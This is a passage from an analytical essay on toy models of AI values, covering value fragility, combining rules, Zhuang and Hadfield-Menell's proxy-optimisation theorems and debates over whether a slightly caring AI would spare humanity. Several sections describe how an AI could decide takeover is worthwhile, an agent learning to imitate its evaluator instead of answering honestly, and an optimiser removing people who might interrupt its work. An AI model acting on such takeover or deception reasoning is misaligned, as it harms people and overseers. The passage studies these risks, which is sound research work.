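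Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) responds to Hibbard's defence. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, labelled positive, and various frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. The system later encounters a molecular smiley face. A concept that includes it fits the training data as well as one that excludes it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to divide those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to *that* number. The division a system settles on depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way and not another, while the correct division depends on what people want.

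Yudkowsky adds that what people count as a smile depends on the task. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley face at once because he knows what he wants his AI to do, and he doesn't notice how much the judgement depends on his own values. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "magical categories" for simple words that are supposed to convey everything the designer wants from the AI.

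The number of possible concepts means that labelled examples alone can't determine which one a system learns. It doesn't show that the system will learn a bad one, and later evidence has favoured Hibbard on this example. Language models can now tell a molecular smiley face from a happy person when asked, so training on large amounts of human writing seems to produce an inductive bias much closer to ours than the number of possible concepts would suggest.

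Yudkowsky also argued that better recognition wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI's concept includes every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile, and nothing else. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it fixes human faces into permanent smiles and makes copies of them. The word "smile" still describes the variable accurately, but "happiness" described it well only as long as people smiled because they were happy.

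The way people have used a word may also fail to settle a new case even when no machine is involved. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support led to a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach anyone whether switching off life support is murder. No ancient Greek was in her condition, so the considerations that matter did not influence how people then used the words "alive" and "dead".

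Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term *model splintering* in 2020 for a more general version of this problem. People form a goal or a rule using one imperfect model of the world. When they or their AI move to another imperfect model, the concepts in the goal no longer apply cleanly. For example, the ideal gas law treats a litre of any gas at a given temperature and pressure as the same situation. The later van der Waals equation distinguishes between gases, so that one situation becomes many.

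Moral concepts also splinter, and it is less clear what to do with the pieces. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models*, a set of slides for a talk, lists "Honour is vital" among moral principles past and present. Honour has since split into several narrower ideas, and someone who inherits the principle has to decide which of them, if any, are still vital. Armstrong also gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. This person could be loyal to both Croatia and Yugoslavia without ranking them. That was no longer possible after Yugoslavia broke up, and the earlier loyalties didn't determine which to put first.

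People extend their concepts as new situations arise. Armstrong hopes that an AI could learn to do the same, or at least notice when a concept is splintering and act cautiously. He doesn't conclude that anyone must define happiness for every possible universe. A toy model of value leaves out this process of extending concepts, because its component has a fixed meaning everywhere in the feasible set. This matters most at the end point of optimisation, where the model gives its most dramatic result. A strong optimiser moves the world to extreme states, but people learned the word "happiness" in ordinary ones, so the name is least reliable there.

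### Whether the agent's variable tracks the quantity

Yudkowsky retells a story about the US Army that may not be true, and he has never traced it to an original source. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all of the 100 other photographs they had held back. On the Pentagon's own photographs, however, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and those of empty forest from sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

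True or not, the story illustrates how a name can be wrong even when the quantity exists, people can measure it and the word, here "tank", is clear. The researchers attached the label to a variable that tracked something else, and their test couldn't reveal the mistake because the held-out photographs had the same flaw. If they had called the network's output G1, they would have had to ask what else it might be tracking.

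Researchers are having a similar argument about using words such as "deceive" and "believe" for language models. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies that describe misbehaviour in human-like terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases safety decisions on them. As *Trilemma* (2026) summarises the objection, researchers observe a behaviour, name it after a mental state from everyday psychology, and then treat the name as proof of that state. McDermott made the same complaint about the name UNDERSTAND.

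*Trilemma*, a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, keeps everyday words such as "goal" because they are useful for prediction. Someone who attributes a goal to an agent after watching the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't, without claiming anything about what the agent experiences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns the same idea into a test. Deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, so the word is useful for describing a model only if researchers can predict the model's actions from beliefs they can get it to report. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the model has beliefs.

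Prediction is a reasonable standard for components of value as well. An internal variable can be called "happiness" if it predicts what the agent will do when happiness occurs without smiles, or smiles without happiness. Cases in which they occur together provide no evidence either way, just as the held-out photographs provided none about tanks. Nobody can run this test in a toy model because the modeller has stipulated what the variable is.

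### When inaccurate names do no harm

Theorists who work on such models can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a theorem about arbitrary components doesn't depend on their names. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted components holds for anything that uses up resources, so renaming the components doesn't affect it. And if things still go wrong in a proof that assumes the components are real, well defined and perfectly accessible to the agent, the pessimistic conclusion is stronger, because real developers would have the same problem plus all the ones the proof leaves out.

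*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), for example, proves a theorem about training an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. The theorem rests on generous assumptions: the AI's picture of the world contains the same variables as the real world, every variable has a unique name, each question refers unambiguously to one variable, and the AI is never wrong about what it observes. One version also assumes that the feedback during training is always correct.

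Training can fail even when every label is right. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer accurately labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. An agent could learn to give either the true answer or the answer the engineer would give. Both agents would score perfectly in training, but they would differ later on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce the agent that imitates its evaluator.

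The argument from generosity is sound here because a method that guaranteed honesty under difficult conditions would also guarantee it under easy ones, so if no method of this kind works when names are unambiguous, none works in general. The paper also drops the generous assumption that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. It shows that *every* agent capable enough to perform optimally then imitates the evaluator, which makes failure certain for these agents, where before it was only possible.

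This defence has limits even for failures. It covers only the assumptions that help the developers, and indifference between equally successful agents is not one of them, because real training methods have inductive biases that might favour honesty. Friedl and colleagues also point out that if an agent's picture of the world has no variable that matches the question, it is hard to say what an honest answer would be. The result can't simply carry over to that case until someone defines honesty for it.

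Perfect measurement can also help an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. In the model with G1 and G2, suppose the agent's meter can't register any value of G1 above 8. The agent gains nothing by raising G1 further and might stop at (8, 6), where U is still 14. With a perfect meter, it continues to (10, 0), and U falls to 10. Because a faulty meter can prevent this loss, a proof that assumes a perfect meter doesn't cover the case of a faulty one.

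The defence fails altogether for positive results. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess a hidden fact correctly and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. But this theorem also depends on the assumption that the agent and the world share the same variables. An agent with no variable for the hidden fact has no best guess to report. The assumption therefore makes the paper's positive result less convincing, even though it strengthens the negative one.

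Estimates of the size of the loss are no more reliable, because a misnamed variable can make them too high or too low. The model with wellbeing and freedom gives a loss of 4 units, but anyone who quotes that figure has to justify the names of both variables. Suppose both variables are accurate at the start, but the agent has actually been maximising a survey score, and wellbeing has risen only to 7 when the score reaches 10. The loss is then 7. If instead the variable called "freedom" counts only legal rights, and people who have lost all of them still have freedom worth 3 units, the loss is 1.

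## How the rule that combines the components decides the result

In the model with wellbeing and freedom, an agent that maximises wellbeing alone lowers U from 14 to 10, a loss of less than a third. If the modeller had multiplied the two components instead of adding them, U would have fallen from 48 to 0, with the same names, budget, agent and final state of the world.

The same choice matters for a well-known argument that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values in detail. He imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. This mind would replay a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy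 but not the real events those feelings are about. It would feel as if it had made discoveries and helped friends, without doing either. Yudkowsky also describes an agent that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

LessWrong's page on the complexity of value compares the loss of one such value to a wrong digit in a phone number. Someone who dials nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person 90% similar to their friend.

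### Ten components under four rules

Suppose a good future has ten components, each at level 1, and a mistake in an AI's values lowers one of them. The table gives the value of the resulting world under four combining rules. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product, so it gives every component equal weight.

| Combining rule | One component at 0.5 | One component at 0.01 | One component at 0 |
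|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Geometric mean | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Phone number (1 if every component is exactly right, otherwise 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one of ten components disappears, the world keeps nine-tenths of its value under an average but none under a product. The phone number comparison implies a rule even harsher than multiplication. If one component is 1% too low, the product is only 1% too low, but a phone number with one digit slightly wrong is as useless as one with a digit completely wrong.

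The geometric mean and the product rank worlds in the same order, because taking a tenth root never changes which of two numbers is larger. But when one component falls from 1 to 0.01, the geometric mean drops by 37% and the product by 99%. Anyone who claims that *nearly all* value would disappear therefore has to justify measuring value on a particular scale.

Yudkowsky's own claim is weaker than the phone number suggests. He writes that not every "single blow" would shatter all value, only that more than one would. A rule that fits this claim multiplies a few critical components and averages the others:

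U = novelty × consciousness × contact with reality × (average of the other seven)

Losing humour, if it is one of the other seven components, lowers U from 1 to 6/7, or about 0.86, while losing novelty lowers it to 0. An error that removed one component at random would therefore reduce U to 0 three times in ten. The argument for fragility then depends on which and how many components are critical, and the phone number example doesn't help settle this because every digit is critical.

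### Reasons for adding and reasons for multiplying

Adding makes sense if each component is worth something regardless of the others. A world that loses all its humour but keeps its friendship seems to keep the value of that friendship. LessWrong's page notes that people seem to value a fair number of things that don't reduce to one another. This is a good reason to put several components in the model, but it doesn't favour either rule. Friendship can be irreducible to beauty even if a world with friendship and no beauty is still good.

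Multiplying the components makes sense if one of them must be present for the others to have value. Consciousness is the most plausible example. If nobody is conscious, nobody enjoys the discoveries or the music, and Yudkowsky thinks such a universe "might as well not be". On this view, most of the other nine components have no value without consciousness.

The same case is harder to make for novelty and contact with reality. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, hold views on which it would be fine to repeat the best experience for ever or to live in an experience machine. Such a machine gives people wonderful experiences of things that aren't happening. These people may be wrong, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about ethics, and the formula only reflects which side the modeller has taken.

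The boredom example also depends on how value adds up over time. Suppose the optimal experience is worth 10 and the mind has it a thousand times. If every replay counts in full, the total is 10,000. If repeats count for nothing, the total is 10, a tiny fraction of what a thousand different experiences could have been worth. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something close to the second rule. Even under that rule, the future contains one excellent experience, so it has almost no value only in comparison with what was possible.

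Multiplication also requires a meaningful zero. Suppose the modeller measures each component from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. If nine components are at their highest level and one is at its lowest, the product is 2⁹ × 1 = 512, half of the maximum of 1,024. The same world was worth nothing on the original scale. Shifting every scale in this way changes how a product ranks worlds, but not how a sum does. To get a total collapse, the modeller must first set zero at the point where the lack of that component makes everything else worthless, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

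### Whether boredom can go missing on its own

The combining rule matters only if a value missing from the AI leads to a missing component in the world. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which an omitted component falls to its lower bound. But some critics doubt that a capable agent could lack boredom. They argue that an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways of reaching its goal, so any AI that does science or builds spaceships has to explore. One commenter added that fruit flies and the coast guard both search in Lévy flights, patterns of many short moves broken up by occasional long ones. The commenter considered these patterns mathematically optimal and took this as a sign that boredom isn't peculiar to humans.

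Yudkowsky answers this objection in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He agrees that a paperclip maximiser would use some of its resources to look for better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. It would do most of this research at the beginning, when a discovery could improve all the work still to come. As further research brought smaller and smaller gains, it would increasingly turn to production, repeating the best method it had found.

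Suppose an agent has 1,000 turns and a method that makes 10 paperclips per turn. It can give up a turn's production to try something new, with a 1% chance of finding the best possible method, which makes 12. Each trial gives up 10 paperclips for an expected gain of 0.01 × 2, or 0.02, per remaining turn, so trials are worthwhile only while more than about 500 turns remain. If the agent has found nothing by the halfway point, it stops searching and makes 10 paperclips per turn until the end. A person with an ordinary taste for variety would still want some variety in the second half, and would accept fewer paperclips to get it.

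The two kinds of exploration also have different aims. The agent in this example looks for new ways to make paperclips and has no reason to look for new music. It also wouldn't need to share our idea of what counts as "the same thing". Yudkowsky mentions a video game level whose pixels change colour slightly each time. People would find it as repetitive as an unchanged level, but aliens with a narrower idea of sameness might be happy to play it for ever.

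This is a good reply to the claim that usefulness alone would give an AI the human taste for novelty. It is less convincing as a prediction that the future would be monotonous, because it assumes the world stays the same long enough for the agent to find the best method. If the agent has rivals who keep changing their tactics, exploration stays useful. Such a future would contain plenty of change, though perhaps little that people would enjoy. In a comment on his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky gave an evolved alien species a medium chance of having something like human boredom, and a paperclip maximiser a low chance.

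Some readers also doubted that boredom is as important to people as Yudkowsky thinks. One asked whether he was describing the human concept of boredom or his own, since many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another pointed to people who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still have fun. If they are right, novelty may be a component to average rather than multiply. Whether any real training process could produce an agent with every human value except one is an empirical question, which depends on whether learned values can change separately.

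### How far fragility extends

According to Carlsmith, the general lesson people take from Yudkowsky is that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless places. He credits Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, with noticing that leaving out boredom, contact with reality or consciousness is a rather special way of being slightly wrong. Yudkowsky sometimes makes a much broader claim. He has written that if someone started with an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI using it would fall off rapidly. The three examples don't support this claim, because each one removes an entire component that Yudkowsky considers critical.

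The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law about extreme cases. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function correlates with true utility in ordinary situations. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of possible worlds, and somewhere in that space the correlation weakens and then disappears. Once it has disappeared completely, you should expect the world that scores highest on the wrong function to be about as good as one chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter is almost certainly worthless to people.

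Carlsmith doesn't consider this airtight, since it still requires an explanation of when and why the two functions diverge. The combining rule is part of that explanation. Suppose ten components share 10 units of a resource, and each uses the square of its level, so that the best world by a simple sum has every component at 1. An agent that leaves out one component will set it to zero and raise the other nine to about 1.05 each. The sum falls only from 10 to about 9.5, so the agent's favourite world is still far better than a random one. If the components are multiplied instead, the total value falls from 1 to zero.

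In a later essay on value fragility and takeover, Carlsmith gives some exceptions to the general claim. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied with the work of an agent that wants as many as possible, although the reverse isn't true. People whose ethics focus on preventing suffering have little to fear from a random world, since rocks and paperclips don't suffer. Fragility can also fail if one agent places some weight on how well things go by the other's standards. He suspects that constant talk of paperclips makes fragility seem more plausible than it is. An AI might try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd ideas of what these words mean. It isn't clear how much optimisation it would take before its behaviour became very different from what people wanted.

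The argument from extremal Goodhart doesn't mention AI, so it should also apply to people whose values differ. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, a blogger, on moral systems that agree about everyday matters, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but disagree wildly in extreme cases. A utilitarian who follows the theory far enough might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Utilitarians also disagree with one another. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to eliminate suffering. The two groups share a great deal, but an empty universe would perfectly achieve the negative utilitarian's goal and be a disaster to the classical utilitarian, because it would contain no suffering and no happiness.

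If small differences are enough to destroy all value, nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that changes their mind a little. Carlsmith follows the reasoning this far but doesn't accept it, and he thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they were in charge. One possible reply is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it is true, or if people's values aren't fragile relative to one another for some other reason, we need to know whether the same reason applies to AI systems. Their values might differ from ours by much more than one person's differ from another's, but the argument from extremal Goodhart set no minimum size for the difference.

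Carlsmith also suggests that part of the problem is assuming that somebody will become a dictator. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because laws and the balance of power prevent any one of them from optimising the whole world. But he warns that a world divided between AIs that maximise staples and AIs that maximise thumbtacks might have no people, even though it has no dictator. One reader replied that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, which seems false. The reader accepted that warlike AIs or a natural coalition of AIs against humans could be very dangerous.

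### What a prediction of takeover needs besides fragility

Fragility is a claim about how good the future would be if a system with slightly wrong values controlled it. Whether a system would try to take control is a separate question. Carlsmith argues in a later essay that the connection between the two depends on how easy it would be to take control.

Suppose an AI could take over with almost no effort or risk, and had so many ways to do it that at least one would involve nothing it objected to. Even if a future run by people gave it 99% of what it wanted, it could still gain the last 1% by taking over. This reasoning could apply even to an AI with excellent values, unless it objected to ruling. It doesn't depend on fragility, although fragility does help explain why people might hate the result.

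When takeover is difficult, fragility also matters because the AI may find a future run by people as worthless as people would find a future run by the AI. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and a future that people control at h. If it has no other objection to trying, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is greater than h. A 2% chance would be enough if h were 0.01, but the AI would need better than a 90% chance if h were 0.9.

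A very low h requires several assumptions besides the fragility of value, and none of them follows from it. The AI has to care about the distant future, and some of what it wants has to require a great deal of resources. If an AI could get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources, people might give it those peacefully, which would make h about 0.99. People would also have to optimise the future hard enough to leave nothing the AI valued. The AI's dislike of the methods it would have to use, such as deception or violence, must not outweigh the gain. Carlsmith adds that people could raise h by making credible commitments to treat AI systems well and share power with them.

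### An AI that cares very slightly about people

The combining rule matters just as much in a dispute about AIs that care about people a little. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would destroy it. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy. Even if it left them alone, they would freeze once it had surrounded the Sun with equipment to collect its light. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and killing them would be easier than guarding against this. Some people expect the AI to care a tiny bit, but Soares replies that making it do so is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

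The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares hadn't put numbers on his argument. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought that most societies would spend far more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in.

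A toy model can represent this disagreement. An AI has one unit of resources, such as the Sun's entire output, and gives a share x to people and the remaining 1 − x to its main goal. It puts a weight of 0.001 on people and 0.999 on the goal. If value rises in proportion to resources, the AI maximises

0.001x + 0.999(1 − x)

Every bit of resources does 999 times as much good, by the AI's standards, when it goes to the main goal. People get nothing. If the AI instead maximises a weighted sum of logarithms,

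0.001 log x + 0.999 log(1 − x)

then each extra bit is worth less to people's side the more they already have. The best split is where moving a little more in either direction brings no gain, so 0.001/x = 0.999/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.001. People get 0.1% of everything, about two million times as much sunlight as the Earth now receives.

| How value rises with resources | What people receive |
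|---|---|
| In proportion, for both people and the main goal | Nothing |
| As the square root, for both | About one part in a million |
| As the logarithm, for both | 0.1% |
| In proportion for the main goal, but people's side is fully satisfied once the Earth keeps its sunlight | The Earth's present sunlight |

The last row is closest to what Christiano had in mind. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so by leaving it alone the AI loses less than a billionth of a unit of value and gains 0.001. The AI spares the Earth even though its values are a simple sum and its main goal has no limit. People survive in this case because they need only a small quantity of resources.

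The row with logarithms is equivalent to multiplication, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This AI ranks outcomes by people's share raised to the power 0.001, multiplied by the goal's share raised to the power 0.999, and that product is zero if people get nothing. The rule that makes human value fragile would therefore also stop a slightly caring AI from abandoning people altogether. Someone who thinks that losing one component ruins the future for us, but that an AI would let one of its own minor components fall to zero, is using multiplication for human values and addition for the AI's. That could be correct, because human and artificial minds may be very different, but it requires an argument about how each kind of mind combines its values, beyond calling human value "fragile".

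### Whether the care would reach people

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77.18 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would hardly miss $77.18, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. The comparison works as a reply to people who think that superintelligences will ignore the Earth simply because the Solar System is large. If the AI in the toy model puts zero weight on people, it gives them nothing under any of the rules.

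He also argues that an AI whose values had a hundred components would probably have at least one that could always benefit from a little more energy, and that one such component would be enough to make the AI want to enclose the whole Sun. This explains why an AI wouldn't stop at a modest share, but it doesn't show that this component would always determine what the AI does. In the last row of the table, the main goal can always use more sunlight, but a small weight on people still decides the result.

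A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay is titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which the commenter put at about 0.1% of his wealth. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But Arnault gives to the causes he chooses, so any particular person may get nothing, and the same money divided equally among everyone on Earth would come to about a cent each.

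Soares made a similar point in his reply to Christiano. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to build an optimised imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. He suggested that people who protect nature might do something comparable if they redesigned it to end the suffering of wild animals.

The toy model gives the same result even if its component is mislabeled. Suppose the variable called "people" measures something like human conversation, and artificial talkers produce five times as much of it as real people do with the same resources. The AI with logarithms still spends 0.1% on this component, but all of that goes to the artificial talkers. The combining rule guarantees a share to whatever the variable measures, even if that isn't people.

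Christiano and Soares continued the argument under a later post. Soares thought there were many ways to care about the preferences of weaker creatures, and that most would turn out badly for them. An AI might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to use them well, or work out what a baby wants without letting it grow up. Christiano answered that if you are trying to help creatures who hate your proposal, you would normally try something else. He said you don't need a perfect theory of someone's wellbeing to know that they don't want you to murder them. He also argued that people evolved to be slightly kind without anyone trying to make them so, so it would be surprising if AI systems trained on human behaviour were a million times less kind. The discussion made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and distort them in some way, instead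 of killing them.

Christiano's own estimates show that even real care might not be enough. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought indifference was a less likely cause than war between AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could be decisive, or a weak AI that had to kill people to win. In these cases, sparing people would take more than a billionth of the AI's resources, and an AI that gave them only a small weight might not do it. Yudkowsky and Soares still maintain, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

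Even if slight care saved people, they might still lose almost everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as the expected outcome, with humanity surviving on a tiny part of the available resources, perhaps because AIs care at least slightly about its welfare. How bad that would be depends on the combining rule in our own true utility. If value rises in proportion to resources, people who keep 0.1% of the resources lose 99.9% of the value they could have had. If good lives on one planet provide most of the value, they lose very little.

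## Leaving out or misweighting components when resources are limited

The combining rule determines how bad it is to lose a component, but not why an optimiser would remove it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave the standard explanation in an online comment, *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

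Russell wrote "often", and there are exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post, tests his claim with the example of an AI that makes widgets. If the AI wants as many widgets as possible, it benefits from controlling the industry and eventually the world. If it wants only an ordinary number, it could apparently do its job in the usual way and leave everything else alone, but the post argues that this can fail when random events affect production. Suppose the AI is trying to make 100 widgets, and its loss is the square of the amount by which it misses. Its expected loss is then the square of its average miss plus the variance of its output. Ordinary work would get the average right, but the AI would still have a reason to make the variance as small as possible, and it could keep reducing it by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing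 people who might interrupt production.

That argument depends on uncertainty, which the models in the rest of this section leave out. In these models, an optimiser pushes a variable to an extreme because resources are scarce.

### Why omitted components fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a claim like Russell's under certain conditions. In its model, a person wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each component of true utility. True utility is continuous, and it rises whenever one component rises and the others stay the same. The person gives the robot a subset proxy, which rises with each component it includes but leaves out at least one.

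As in the happiness-and-beauty model, a budget and lower bounds limit the robot. The cost of a state rises whenever any component rises, so the components compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the robot as a black box, assuming only that it moves through feasible states without jumping and that the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without bound if there is no highest value.

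Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted component is at its lower bound there. The happiness-and-beauty model shows why. In Neth's version, x is happiness, y is beauty, true utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

and neither component is below zero. Suppose an agent that maximises happiness has reached (4, 2), which uses up the whole budget because 16 + 4 = 20. If it lowers beauty from 2 to 1, it frees 2 units of the budget and can raise happiness to about 4.17. If it then lowers beauty from 1 to 0, it can raise happiness to about 4.25. The agent accepts both trades, although each one costs a full unit of beauty for a small fraction of a unit of happiness. It stops only when there is no beauty left to trade.

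The same argument works for any number of components, but only if the proxy keeps rising as happiness rises. An agent told to bring happiness to 3.5 could start at (3, 3) and reach its target without reducing beauty, because 2^3.5 + 2^3 is about 19.3, which is within the resource limit. A target of 4.2 would allow at most 0.7 units of beauty.

The argument also requires that beauty always uses up resources that could produce happiness. Suppose instead that beautiful surroundings make it cheaper to make people happy, and replace the cost with

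2^(x − y/4) + 2^y

An agent that maximises happiness alone now ends at (4.5, 2). It keeps 2 units of beauty only because it would get less happiness without them. True utility is 6.5, higher than at (3, 3), although an agent that maximised true utility could reach about 7.5. Many real components are partly useful in this way. Managers who measure only a factory's output, for example, still have some reason to keep its workers healthy. The claim that omitted components fall to their minimum therefore depends on the assumption that cost rises with every component, which rules out such cases.

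### When the loss has no limit

The first theorem leaves open whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which true utility can end up as low as you like. For every level of true utility, the set of states that reach that level and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact*. In this model, that means the set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that the cost function rules out or that has low true utility.

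If the condition holds, optimising any subset proxy brings true utility to any chosen level or below, provided the lower bound on an omitted component is low enough. To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the feasible states whose true utility is at least the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that one of these states has the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can lower an omitted component and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually leave the set.

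They also prove the converse. If the condition fails, there is a subset proxy and a way of maximising it that keeps bringing true utility back to some fixed level. Neth gives an example in which x + y can't exceed 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The agent can trade each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If neither component can fall below zero, the agent ends at (0, 5), with a true utility of 10. If x can fall to −10, it ends at (−10, 15), with a true utility of 20. The omitted component falls as far as it can, as the first theorem predicts, but true utility rises.

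The choice of proxy matters in this example. If the agent maximised x instead, and y could fall to −10, it would end at (15, −10), where true utility is −5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a component's *sensitivity* as how much true utility rises when the component receives a small amount of additional resources. In Neth's example, y has twice the sensitivity of x, however much y there is. The second theorem applies more naturally when sensitivity declines as a component grows, so that an initially worthwhile tradeoff eventually stops being so.

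### The content-recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise a proxy, revenue plus engagement quality. The site begins with a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

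They present this as a case that meets the conditions of their second theorem, but it doesn't quite. The model requires that lower well-being always frees resources, but a square rises with its component only when the component is not negative. If well-being falls from −1 to −2, its square rises from 1 to 4, so by this formula the site uses more attention to make its community worse off.

This limits what the example can show. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality will reduce diversity and well-being to zero but no further, even if their lower bounds are minus a million, because going below zero would leave less for revenue and engagement quality. Those two end at about 7.07 each, giving a true utility of about 14.1. The best possible ranking has all four components at 5, giving a true utility of 20. The loss is therefore about 29% of the best possible value, and no change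 to the lower bounds can make it larger.

Whether the site ends up worse than it began depends on its starting ranking. True utility falls from 16 to 14.1 if diversity and well-being start at 7 each and the other two components at 1, but rises from 12 to 14.1 if diversity and well-being start at 5 each. The example shows that optimizing a subset proxy can make things worse after an initial improvement, but not that the damage could be unlimited, which would require the cost to keep falling as components go below zero.

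### The lower bound and the starting point

Neth's cost function keeps falling as y becomes more negative, because 2^y shrinks. His example therefore shows which assumptions produce the damage. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a true utility of 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

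Neth's lower bound of zero is one choice among many. The table gives the results for some others.

| Lower bound on beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

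When beauty can fall to −10 instead of zero, the agent gives up ten more units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness. Happiness cannot exceed 4.33 under this budget, so if the bound is lower still, the agent gives up even more beauty for almost no additional happiness.

Every row has the same agent, proxy, budget and true utility, so the lower bound and the starting point decide whether optimisation helps a little or does enormous harm. Anyone who uses the model to argue that an AI would cause a disaster therefore has to say what the lower bound stands for. If zero beauty means that nothing is beautiful, a bound of −10 means that the world can become ugly and that making it ugly saves resources. That may be realistic for some components. A factory that ignores pollution, for example, can do much worse than fail to clean the air. It is less obviously realistic for the originality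 of a department's research, since a paper that contributes nothing is close to the worst case unless it also misleads people.

### Neth's replacements for compactness

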